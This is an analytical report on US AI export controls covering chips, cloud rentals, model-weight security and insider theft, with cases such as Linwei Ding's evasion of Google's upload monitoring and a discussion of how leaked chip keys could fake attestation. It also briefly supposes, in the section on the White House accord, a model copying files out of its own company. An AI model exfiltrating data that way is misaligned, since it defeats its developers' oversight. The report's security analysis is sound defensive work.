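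Press reports, which are not a control, seem to have prompted action where letters from Congress had not. Commerce acted within three weeks of the Financial Times report, more than a year after Cotton had warned Lutnick. Malaysia then said it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven listed companies, according to NextShark. That instruction could apply to servers already in the country, which a ban on new exports cannot remove.

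McGuire doubts that the listing will do much, because BIS omitted Footnote 4, a designation that extends an Entity List entry to more foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that a BIS spokesperson rejected the criticism, saying that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed without a licence was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

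BIS has the stronger argument for now, because the Advanced Computing Foreign Direct Product Rule already gives it jurisdiction over those chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* adds that the listing brings a presumption of denial, which is stricter than the new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia. But the listing now relies on the same rule as the chip and cloud controls. A Footnote 4 entry would have given BIS a second basis for jurisdiction over foreign-made chips if officials or a court narrowed that rule, although both depend on the 2018 Act.

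## What follows when the same firms make chips, run clouds and train models?

Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed but did not run Megaspeed's data centres. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, installs them in its own data centres, rents computing power to other companies and trains its Gemini models. Its employees therefore help to apply the chip, cloud and weight controls, and as an employer it must also follow the rules on deemed exports. Amazon and Microsoft combine the same roles and have invested billions of dollars in outside developers.

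| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Designs and sells TPUs | Google Cloud | Gemini; investment in Anthropic | 16% of cloud services; about 25% of AI computing power |
| Amazon | Designs its own | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | In-house models; investment in Anthropic | 26% of cloud services |
| Microsoft | Designs its own | Azure | In-house models; investment in OpenAI | 19% of cloud services |
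| Nvidia | Largest seller | Investments in cloud companies | Investments in OpenAI and Anthropic | More than half of data-centre GPUs |
| SpaceX | Buys them | Rents out some of its capacity | Grok, through xAI | 3% of cloud services |

The cloud shares are estimates for the third quarter of 2026 by the research firm Synergy. They come from TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) and, for SpaceX, ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). These shares cover all cloud infrastructure, and AI services make up only about a third of that market. Google's share of computing power is an estimate for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nvidia's share of GPUs, the type of processor it sells for AI, comes from The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

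Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon.

### Investment links

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined three of these relationships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It reported that by January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of the money was due to return to the investors as cloud spending. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on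 Google's.

FTC staff also found that several partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core intellectual property, which can include models, training methods and source code. At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to build advanced models itself. Partners planned to design chips together, and some could place engineers in each other's companies. At least one developer effectively had to offer its newest models on its partner's cloud as soon as it offered them directly, so a copy of the weights would have to run there from the first day. Legally separate companies can therefore share the secrets that weight and personnel controls are meant to protect.

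FTC staff were studying competition and did not assess security. They also removed many names and details to protect commercial secrets, so readers often cannot tell which terms belonged to which partnership.

Chip, cloud and model companies have since formed more ties with one another. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI now has several. Google sells TPU systems to other data-centre operators, and IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports supply deals through Oracle and Crux AI. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's competitors, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer with several cloud providers depends less on any one of them, but if it runs its best model on all of them, a thief can target the one with the weakest security.

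Nvidia's investments worry competition authorities in several countries. Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, reports that the French authority raised concerns about Nvidia's stakes in AI-focused cloud providers. She adds that the British authority found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

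On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than three million AI models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI.

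Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face matters less for the four controls than for competition, because Hugging Face is best known for distributing weights that developers have chosen to publish. It could matter for the controls if someone uploaded stolen weights to the site. Nvidia would then have to remove them, and it would have interests on both sides, because it sells chips to people who run downloaded models and has invested in developers whose weights might be stolen.

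### One commercial interest in several checks

A chip supplier that questions a buyer closely may lose a sale. If the supplier owns part of the buyer, it may also lose a share of the buyer's rental income.

Suppose a supplier could make a $5 million profit on an illegal $10 million chip sale. If the maximum civil fine is $20 million, the sale is profitable on average when the chance of a full fine is below 25%. If the supplier also expects to gain $1 million through its stake in the data centre that will rent out the chips, that threshold rises to 30%. The stake adds only a modest incentive in this invented example, which ignores criminal penalties and damage to the supplier's reputation. But it gives the same managers a reason to be lax about both the buyer and the customers who rent the chips.

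Developers and their investors, by contrast, have an incentive to protect model weights strictly. A developer whose weights leak loses control of an expensive product, and its investors lose money too. Google and Amazon therefore have a financial reason to want good security at Anthropic, although press reports cited by the FTC say their shares carry no votes. Much the same is true of trade secrets. Common ownership is more likely to weaken checks on customers than protections against theft, because strict customer checks cost a company revenue.

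### One department behind several controls

A company can use a single customer record for chip sales, cloud rentals and access to its most capable models. If an analyst records a Chinese developer's front company as Singaporean, all three sales desks may accept it as a customer, even if the managers are honest.

Giving each desk its own investigators is only sometimes safer. Suppose each check has a 10% chance of missing the front company's real owner, independently of the others.

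| Arrangement | Front company obtains at least one product | Front company obtains all three |
|---|---|---|
| One check used by all three desks | 10% | 10% |
| Three separate checks | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three separate checks, where one refusal binds every desk | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If a refusal at one check doesn't bind the others, three separate checks are worse than a single check at stopping a front company that wants any computing power it can get, because it has three chances, but much better at stopping one that needs all three products. Making each refusal binding on all three checks cuts the risk that a front company gets at least one product from 27% to 0.1%, and leaves the risk that it gets all three at 0.1%. A seller of all three products can introduce binding refusals without asking a competitor for its records.

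Real checks would do worse than the table suggests, because their failures would not be fully independent. Binding refusals would also turn away more honest customers. If each of the three desks wrongly refuses 2% of them, together they refuse about 6%, which would give sales managers a reason to resist the arrangement.

Weight controls can fail together with the other controls if they share a security team or sign-in system. If one system controls which employees can approve cloud customers and which can open model-weight files, an attacker who takes it over could approve a false customer and copy the weights. A developer without its own data centres may face the same risk at its cloud provider. The largest clouds host models from OpenAI and Anthropic for other customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so the companies that check who rents their machines also guard machines that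 run another company's weights.

Companies seldom publish how they divide control over customer records and model weights, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often the same administrators control both. An inspector could find out by asking each company who can change a customer's record and who can grant access to weights.

### Checks that the rules leave to sellers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has too few investigators to examine every buyer, so it requires companies to examine one another. In January 2025 it set out extra checks for chip factories and for the companies that package and test chips. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that members of the public had asked for such procedures. The November 2026 rule goes further. Holland & Knight explain that factories now need a licence to transfer certain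 advanced chips anywhere unless the chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status.

Remote access involves a longer chain, in which the data centre checks its tenants and the supplier keeps records of those checks for BIS. Relying on this chain makes sense for a small agency, because a supplier that wants to sell more chips can get information that an American official abroad might wait months for. But the supplier mostly reads what the data centre gives it, so a false tenant record can pass through the chain without a second check.

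When the supplier and the data centre belong to one company, there is also one fewer company to check who uses the chips. Suppose Google ships TPUs to a data centre that it owns in Singapore. It does not need the new country licence, because the recipient's parent is American. It still needs a licence if it knows that the site will give Chinese companies more than the permitted amount of computing power, but it judges that from its own customer records. The monthly report to BIS describes the shipment and the parties to it, but need not name whoever rents the chips later. If Google sells the same system to Oracle, a second company has to look at the records.

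Lenders could add a check from outside the chain. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's briefing, recommends that lenders examine export-control risks before financing a data centre and write compliance duties into the loan. Lenders have an incentive to do this because a data centre that loses access to American chips may be unable to repay. The incentive is imperfect, since a large Chinese tenant also helps to repay the loan. Host governments can also collect information independently. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

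### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under its four commitments, each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test that monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent committee of its board (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*).

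The commitments concern how models behave, including whether they might help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or break into computer systems. None of them covers chip sales, cloud customers, the hiring of foreign engineers or the theft of weights by outsiders. The monitoring might still protect weights indirectly by revealing a model that was copying files out of its own company.

The six signatories are also not fully independent of one another. Google has invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The signatories promised to meet to agree on standards, so a weakness they all overlook could end up in all six companies. Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest clouds, did not sign.

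The outside audits are the most promising part. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe one testing method, so a company could hire a lenient auditor. But six auditors using different methods are less likely to miss the same problem than one auditor inspecting every company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the commitments should give people more confidence that the technology will work as intended. The public cannot judge that until auditors report what they found and whether the companies fixed it. The accord is also voluntary, so a company that dislikes the findings can withdraw.

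According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If lawmakers did so, they could extend the audits to customer checks and model-weight security, where outside auditors would do more to back up the four controls.

### The case for a few large companies

Defenders of concentration can argue that it makes oversight easier. If five companies own 71% of AI computing power, officials can learn how most of it is used by examining five sets of records. They would need far more staff to learn as much from 500 small operators in dozens of countries. The November rule's exception for American-headquartered recipients reflects a similar judgement.

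Large companies also have little to gain from a bad customer. The limit on remote access is about 758 H100 chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting out that many would bring in about $20 million a year. Amazon's cloud business is taking in revenue at a rate of $184 billion a year, so the contract would add about 0.01%. For a small cloud company with revenue of $100 million, it would add 20%. Amazon would be risking government contracts, export privileges and its reputation for a negligible sum, while the small company might risk bankruptcy by refusing.

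Larger companies can also afford better security. A company has to hire specialists, monitor its networks at night and rehearse its response to a break-in whether it runs one data centre or fifty, so a large company can spread the cost over more sites. It can also compare chip deliveries with electricity use and rental bills to notice a missing server that a company with only one of these records would overlook.

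A company that both makes chips and runs clouds can also remove an opportunity for smuggling. If Google makes TPUs for its own data centres, they never pass through a trader who could divert them. This may be the best reason to prefer integrated companies, but it became weaker when Google began to sell TPU systems to other operators.

These arguments are strong for the cloud control and for chips that stay with their first owner. They are nearly as strong for weight security, though a cloud that hosts several developers' models is a more valuable target. They are weaker for personnel controls. A large employer can afford good lawyers and careful deemed-export procedures, but it may also have more foreign engineers to license, and employees who leave will still remember how a model was trained.

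Oversight of the largest companies doesn't cover the rest of the market. Epoch's figures imply a world total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Excluding those held by the five largest American owners and the roughly 5% owned by Chinese companies leaves about 4.8 million, enough for more than 6,000 clusters at the remote-access limit. Other large companies, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, own some of this remainder. But a Chinese developer needs only one careless seller, and will probably look for it among the small companies.

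A large company may also be too important to punish. Barring Nvidia from exporting for a year would hurt its customers and much of the American AI industry, so a threat to do so is not very credible. The Justice Department's competition inquiry into Nvidia began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump, which suggests that size does not prevent scrutiny, although the inquiry has not yet led to any public penalty.

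### Keeping units separate

A common owner can make two controls fail together only if some cause can affect both through that owner. Companies can block many of those causes without splitting up.

Separate staff help protect against a mistaken or pressured manager. The people who approve customers should not report to the people who earn commission from them, and a team that guards weights should have its own administrators. Separate keys help protect against intruders. If a developer encrypts its stored weights and alone holds the key, an intruder who breaks into the cloud company's storage gets only unreadable files. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so this protection also depends on the hardware. Separate auditors can catch problems that one auditor would miss, if neither simply relies on the other's report.

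A company's statement that its teams are separate is weak evidence that they act separately. One cloud company said publicly that different teams decided to invest in its AI partner and negotiated the partner's cloud spending. Yet FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies they studied linked the two decisions, and one cloud company had listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. These documents concern commercial deals, not security controls, and may not have come from the company that made the claim. They are still a reason why an auditor should check who actually approved past decisions.

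Separate units also answer to the same senior executives. A chief executive can cut both units' security budgets in a bad year or tell both teams to make an exception for a favoured customer. Protection against this has to come from people the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as independent directors, outside auditors who report to them, and government inspectors.

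## Can one insider defeat several controls?

An insider is a person who misuses their authorised access to an organisation, or whom others use to misuse it. One insider can defeat several controls only if their access extends to more than one of them. Separating units protects little if one employee can reach what all of them guard.

An engineer who can copy model weights and knows how to run and improve the model can hand a buyer a working product. Without that know-how, the buyer's engineers would have to work out which software and settings the model needs. Someone who takes both chip designs and data-centre software helps a foreign company design its own hardware and make thousands of chips work together. A compliance manager might approve a front company first as a chip buyer and then as a cloud customer. By contrast, a warehouse manager who lets a pallet of servers disappear defeats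 only the chip control.

Personnel controls are meant to stop insiders who would steal, so they help protect the other three controls, but they can also be a shared cause of failure. A failed shipping inspection loses one shipment, while a vetting failure exposes everything the employee can reach. Vetting addresses the root cause, which is the employee's decision to steal. Limits on access address the coupling factor, which is the breadth of the employee's access. Vetting is less reliable than limiting access because an honest recruit may become a thief years later.

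### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform, and the AI models and applications that ran on them. He began copying files in May 2022. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he became a US permanent resident in 2021, so deemed-export rules no longer applied to him.

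The indictment sorts the trade secrets into seven categories, four on hardware and three on software:

- Hardware: the internal workings of Google's TPU chips; the design and performance of TPU chips, machines and systems; the machines and systems that Google built around GPUs from another company; and a chip component of Google's SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between computers.
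- Software: the programs that coordinate large groups of TPUs; the programs that do the same for GPUs; and the networking software for the SmartNIC.

The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), an earlier version with only four counts, is more specific about some of the files. It lists designs for versions 4 and 6 of the TPU, as well as the Cluster Management System, which assigns work to the chips in a data centre.

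None of the categories includes model weights. Neither indictment shows whether Ding could open weight files, so a barrier may have stopped him, or he may have wanted something else.

The theft breached the personnel controls, but it did not by itself defeat the chip control. A company with TPU designs still needs a factory that can make the chips, and US rules restrict Chinese companies' access to both chipmaking tools and foreign manufacturers. The software designs were probably more immediately useful because they could help a company get more out of the chips it already had, though its engineers would have had to adapt designs written for Google's machines. Ding advertised the combination of chips and software, telling investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes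 AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

Published figures for the size of the theft vary widely. The first indictment cited more than 500 confidential files and the second more than 1,000. The Wire China gives the prosecutors' totals as 105 trade secrets and more than 1,200 documents totaling over 14,000 pages. The Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The 14,000-page total probably includes confidential material that was not a trade secret.

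### How Google found the theft

Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's software monitored certain transfers out of its network, but this method helped him evade immediate detection. He continued until May 2023. Google noticed only that December, when he uploaded more files while in China.

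A Google investigator questioned Ding on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and signed a statement that he had permanently deleted his copies. He did not mention the earlier uploads. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which would have been after he signed the statement.

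About three days after he resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up, Zhisuan. According to the indictment, Google searched the history of his network activity only after learning this, and found a year of uploads. The evidence had apparently been in Google's logs for up to 19 months. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

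Google also checked its camera footage, which showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance on three days when he was in China. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* cites a report that the employee was an intern. Because a badge reader records only the card, Ding needed just one colleague's help to make it look as if he was at work.

### Verdict and sentence

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to intend or know that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he found too little evidence of such intent or knowledge but upheld the theft convictions.

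Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, attribute the outcome partly to timing. The charges covered conduct up to April 2023, but Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme until that December. They also point to his ineptitude. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

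On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered restitution of more than $189,000. Mint reports a fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. The prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months but was far below the ten-year maximum for each count.

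The sentence is a modest deterrent. Rongshu, another Chinese start-up, offered Ding a salary of about $14,800 a month in 2022, so the restitution equals roughly a year of that salary. But his lawyers say he has also lost his career in the industry, and he may have to leave the United States.

Ding is appealing his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

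It is unclear whether anyone in China benefited from the files. Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct, and Courthouse News reports that he argued he was never able to disclose the secrets. Both claims come from the defence, but they fit the judge's low opinion of the scheme.

### A chip process, diverted servers and a hidden recorder

Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers in August 2025 over trade secrets from TSMC's 2-nanometre chipmaking process, then its most advanced. One had left TSMC for the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker, and the other two worked at TSMC. Prosecutors alleged that the former employee obtained confidential files through his old colleagues to help Tokyo Electron win orders for its etching machines. TSMC had detected the unusual activity through its monitoring.

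The alleged beneficiary was a supplier from a U.S. ally, not a Chinese chipmaker. The charges also concerned manufacturing know-how, not customers' chip designs or AI models. Such know-how could still weaken the chip control in the long run if it reached a Chinese factory.

The diverted-server case that the head of BIS cited to Congress involved more senior people. Prosecutors in New York announced the indictment of three men in March 2026. Two worked for Super Micro, a Californian server maker. One was a co-founder, senior vice-president and board member, and the other was general manager of its Taiwan office. The third man was an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the men sold servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed them on to China, and that the men used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

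If the allegations are true, the accused got past several checks within one control. They could bring in the orders, and inspectors who counted dummy servers would have confirmed a false sales record. The charges do not concern model weights or chip designs.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors later charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, according to AP's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

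Alfozan was not authorized to enter the room, which had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed him near it almost a dozen times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says recorded him going in and checking behind the television. According to the criminal complaint, staff also found a similar recorder in an unattended bag with his wallet and identification.

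A hidden recorder gets around limits on who may open which files by capturing what people in the room say. Executives might discuss chip purchases, cloud contracts and unreleased models in a single meeting, but they would not read out model weights, which consist of billions of numbers or more. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, but the FBI was still investigating at the time, so later evidence could contradict it. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

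| Case | Position | What the insider reached | What was not reached, or not alleged | How it came to light | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Software engineer | Chip and hardware designs; software for large clusters | Model weights | Uploads from China, then a public investor pitch | Whether anyone else used the files; appeal pending |
| TSMC | One former and two serving engineers | Files on the 2-nanometre process, prosecutors say | AI models; customers' chip designs | TSMC's own monitoring | Any use of the files by a Chinese company, which prosecutors did not allege |
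| Diverted servers | Co-founder and Taiwan manager of a server maker; outside broker | Sales and inspections, prosecutors say | Model weights; chip designs | Federal investigation | The alleged diversion and deception |
| OpenAI | Engineer | An executive conference room, prosecutors say | Weights, source code and customer data, on the company's early account | Staff found the recorder | The charge, the motive and what the device recorded |

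### Limiting what one person can reach

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, is the most detailed public guide to protecting weights. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably keep out.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts |
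| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies in their top-priority operations |

SL3 is the first security level that covers insiders, but a state can also recruit an insider to help its hackers, so the higher levels have to cover both at once. RAND recommends, among other measures, storing weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access and running a programme to detect insider threats.

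A short access list is the simplest of these safeguards. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee with access to a model's weights has a one-in-2,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 10% if 200 employees have access, and about 1% if 20 do.

Two-person approval means that nobody can copy the weights until a second person agrees. If all 200 employees keep their access and approvers grant one improper request in five, this rule cuts the chance of a successful theft from about 10% to about 2%. That assumes a thief gives up after one refusal. A thief who can ask five colleagues will get approval about two times in three, so the security team should hear of every refusal. The approver also has to understand the request. Ding's case involved a second person too, but the colleague who scanned his badge made the deception easier.

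Companies can also divide duties so that no one person holds everything a thief needs. If all 200 employees can copy the weights and know how the company trained the model, any one of them could sell both. If 100 of them handle only the weights and the other 100 know only the training methods, the chance that someone tries to steal something is still about 10%. But the chance that both are stolen in the same year falls to about 0.2% if the thieves act independently. A foreign intelligence service that recruits in both groups would raise that figure.

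Dividing duties interferes with jobs that require broad knowledge. Ding's work was to make GPUs run efficiently, and an engineer cannot do that without understanding both the chips and the software. Companies can restrict the copying of large numbers of files more easily than they can divide that knowledge, for example by letting engineers read design documents on a system that blocks uploads to personal accounts.

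An insider cannot erase the evidence if someone else keeps the logs. The logs should also cover AI agents with broad access, since an agent can copy files faster than a person. Google's logs survived and eventually revealed what Ding had done, but nobody connected the entries in time to prevent the theft. Logs work better if reviewers are required to check them and do not report to the managers whose teams they watch.

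### How far developers have got

Anthropic reported some of these measures in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter security standard for its most capable model, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. But Anthropic did not claim that the standard protected against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a state. RAND had concluded a year earlier that developers could not yet reach SL5 and would probably need help from national-security agencies to do so.

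A 2026 incident at OpenAI provides more recent evidence about security at a leading developer, though it is only one case. By the company's account, either the protections around its weights held or the engineer never tested them. Physical security was weaker, since an engineer who wasn't authorized to enter an executive room was allegedly able to hide a recorder there and return to check it. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

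Both accounts come from the developers themselves. An outside auditor could test them by comparing the list of people who can copy weights with the list of people who know the training methods, and by trying to obtain an approval that the company should refuse.

### Four cases and a biased sample

None of these four cases shows one person defeating two of the four kinds of control. Ding came closest, because he took material on chips and the software that runs them, but he got all of it by breaching one company's personnel controls. The accused in the server case held more power than Ding and allegedly used it only against the chip control.

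Four cases are too few to show that wider failures are rare. If half of all insiders defeated several controls, a random sample of four would include no such insider about 6% of the time. These cases are also not a random sample, since they include only people whom a company or the authorities noticed. Ding uploaded files from China and pitched his start-up in public. A more careful thief could have sold the same files quietly and stayed at Google. Companies may also prefer to dismiss a suspect without publicity, and governments may keep espionage cases secret.

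Known cases could also be biased towards broad thefts. An insider who takes weights, designs and customer records has to enter more systems and leaves traces in each, so the theft may be easier to detect than a narrower one. Prosecutors also have good reason to publicise the most serious cases they can prove. If so, the absence of a proven theft across several controls is mildly reassuring, at least about insiders who act without a state's help.

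## Do the technical safeguards share weaknesses?

An outsider who breaks into computers can also reach several safeguards at once, if those safeguards run on the same hardware or software. Four kinds of component support most of the technical safeguards on AI:

- Chip keys. The manufacturer gives each advanced chip a secret number, called a private key. The chip uses the key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
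- Firmware. This is the low-level software that starts the chip before any other program runs.
- Isolation software. Cloud companies use it to let several customers share machines without seeing one another's data.
- Sign-in systems. They determine who can log in and what each person can open.

A shared sign-in system obviously links the cloud and weight controls. Chip keys also link safeguards that seem unrelated.

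### One key, three uses

A chip proves its identity to a remote computer through attestation, which Nvidia defines as the cryptographic verification of claims about hardware and software. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware as it starts. When the remote computer requests proof, the chip signs the fingerprint with its private key. Nvidia's verification service compares the fingerprint with the expected value and returns a pass or a fail. A pass means that the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered, provided nobody else has the key, but the firmware may still have flaws.

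Officials could use this signature to confirm a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a quick reply rules out a more distant location, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Without the signature, any nearby computer could answer in the chip's place.

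Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this kind of timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres.

Cloud customers also use attestation to check that confidential computing is switched on. With confidential computing, the processor itself shields each customer's data while programs are using it, so customers rely on the chip maker, rather than the cloud company's software, to keep their data private. *EnclaveX*, a 2026 paper on confidential AI, describes how Nvidia's H100 and H200 extend this protection from a server's central processor to its GPU.

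The same check can protect model weights. A developer that rents hardware can send its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only after the machine passes attestation. The data centre can then run the model without being able to read the weights.

If someone copied a chip's private key, all three checks would become unreliable. A signed reply from Malaysia might come from a computer that holds a copy of the key, while the chip itself is in China. A customer might send data to an unprotected machine, or a developer might send model weights to one.

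Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would need 1,000 leaked keys to hide 1,000 chips. A thief who wanted model weights might need only one, unless the developer accepted only particular chips. A flaw in the design or firmware of a product line could expose every chip in that line.

A fault in Nvidia's verification service could also affect many checks, including some that appear to come from another company. Intel's attestation service, for example, forwards the evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia for verification.

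None of this identifies the person or company renting the chips, so a compromised chip key would do little direct harm to the cloud control. Confidential computing may even make that control harder to apply, because an operator that cannot read a customer's data may not know what the customer is training. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests developing monitoring tools that preserve customers' privacy.

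### Deployed, on trial and proposed

| Safeguard | Control it supports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware checks on GPUs | Chip, weight | Generally available in Nvidia's monitoring tool for its two newest chip generations |
| Location checks with that tool | Chip | Some customers use the tool; Nvidia plans to require it of some cloud companies |
| Location checks by timed signal | Chip | Demonstrated on H100s |
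| Confidential computing for cloud customers | Weight | On sale from Microsoft and Google |
| Protection of weights on a GPU in use | Weight | Available since the H100, but hard to put into production |
| Licences that a chip's owner must renew to keep its full speed | Chip | Proposed |
| Limits on which other chips a chip can communicate with | Chip | Proposed |

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It gave no start date. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as four H100s, 100,000 GPUs would amount to about 2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures.

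Fleet Intelligence can monitor older chips such as the H100, but it performs attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Its identity check uses technology from Nvidia's confidential-computing products, which confirms that the safeguards share underlying technology. Nvidia's product description explains the identity check in detail but doesn't explain how the tool determines location.

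The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on advanced chips sent abroad. Senator Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill.

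The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require electronic tracking. The March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and counts periodic on-site audits as one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text does not require surprise visits, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

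Much of the debate has been about whether chip tracking is feasible. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's November announcement makes the industry's objection hard to sustain, at least for newer chips.

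Another objection is that compulsory mechanisms could become targets. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that the Act could create new vulnerabilities and lead to remote "kill switches". This is a strong argument against a feature that can disable chips, since an attacker who took control of it could shut down many data centres, but it is weaker against a location check, which needs no such feature and can use a key the chip already has.

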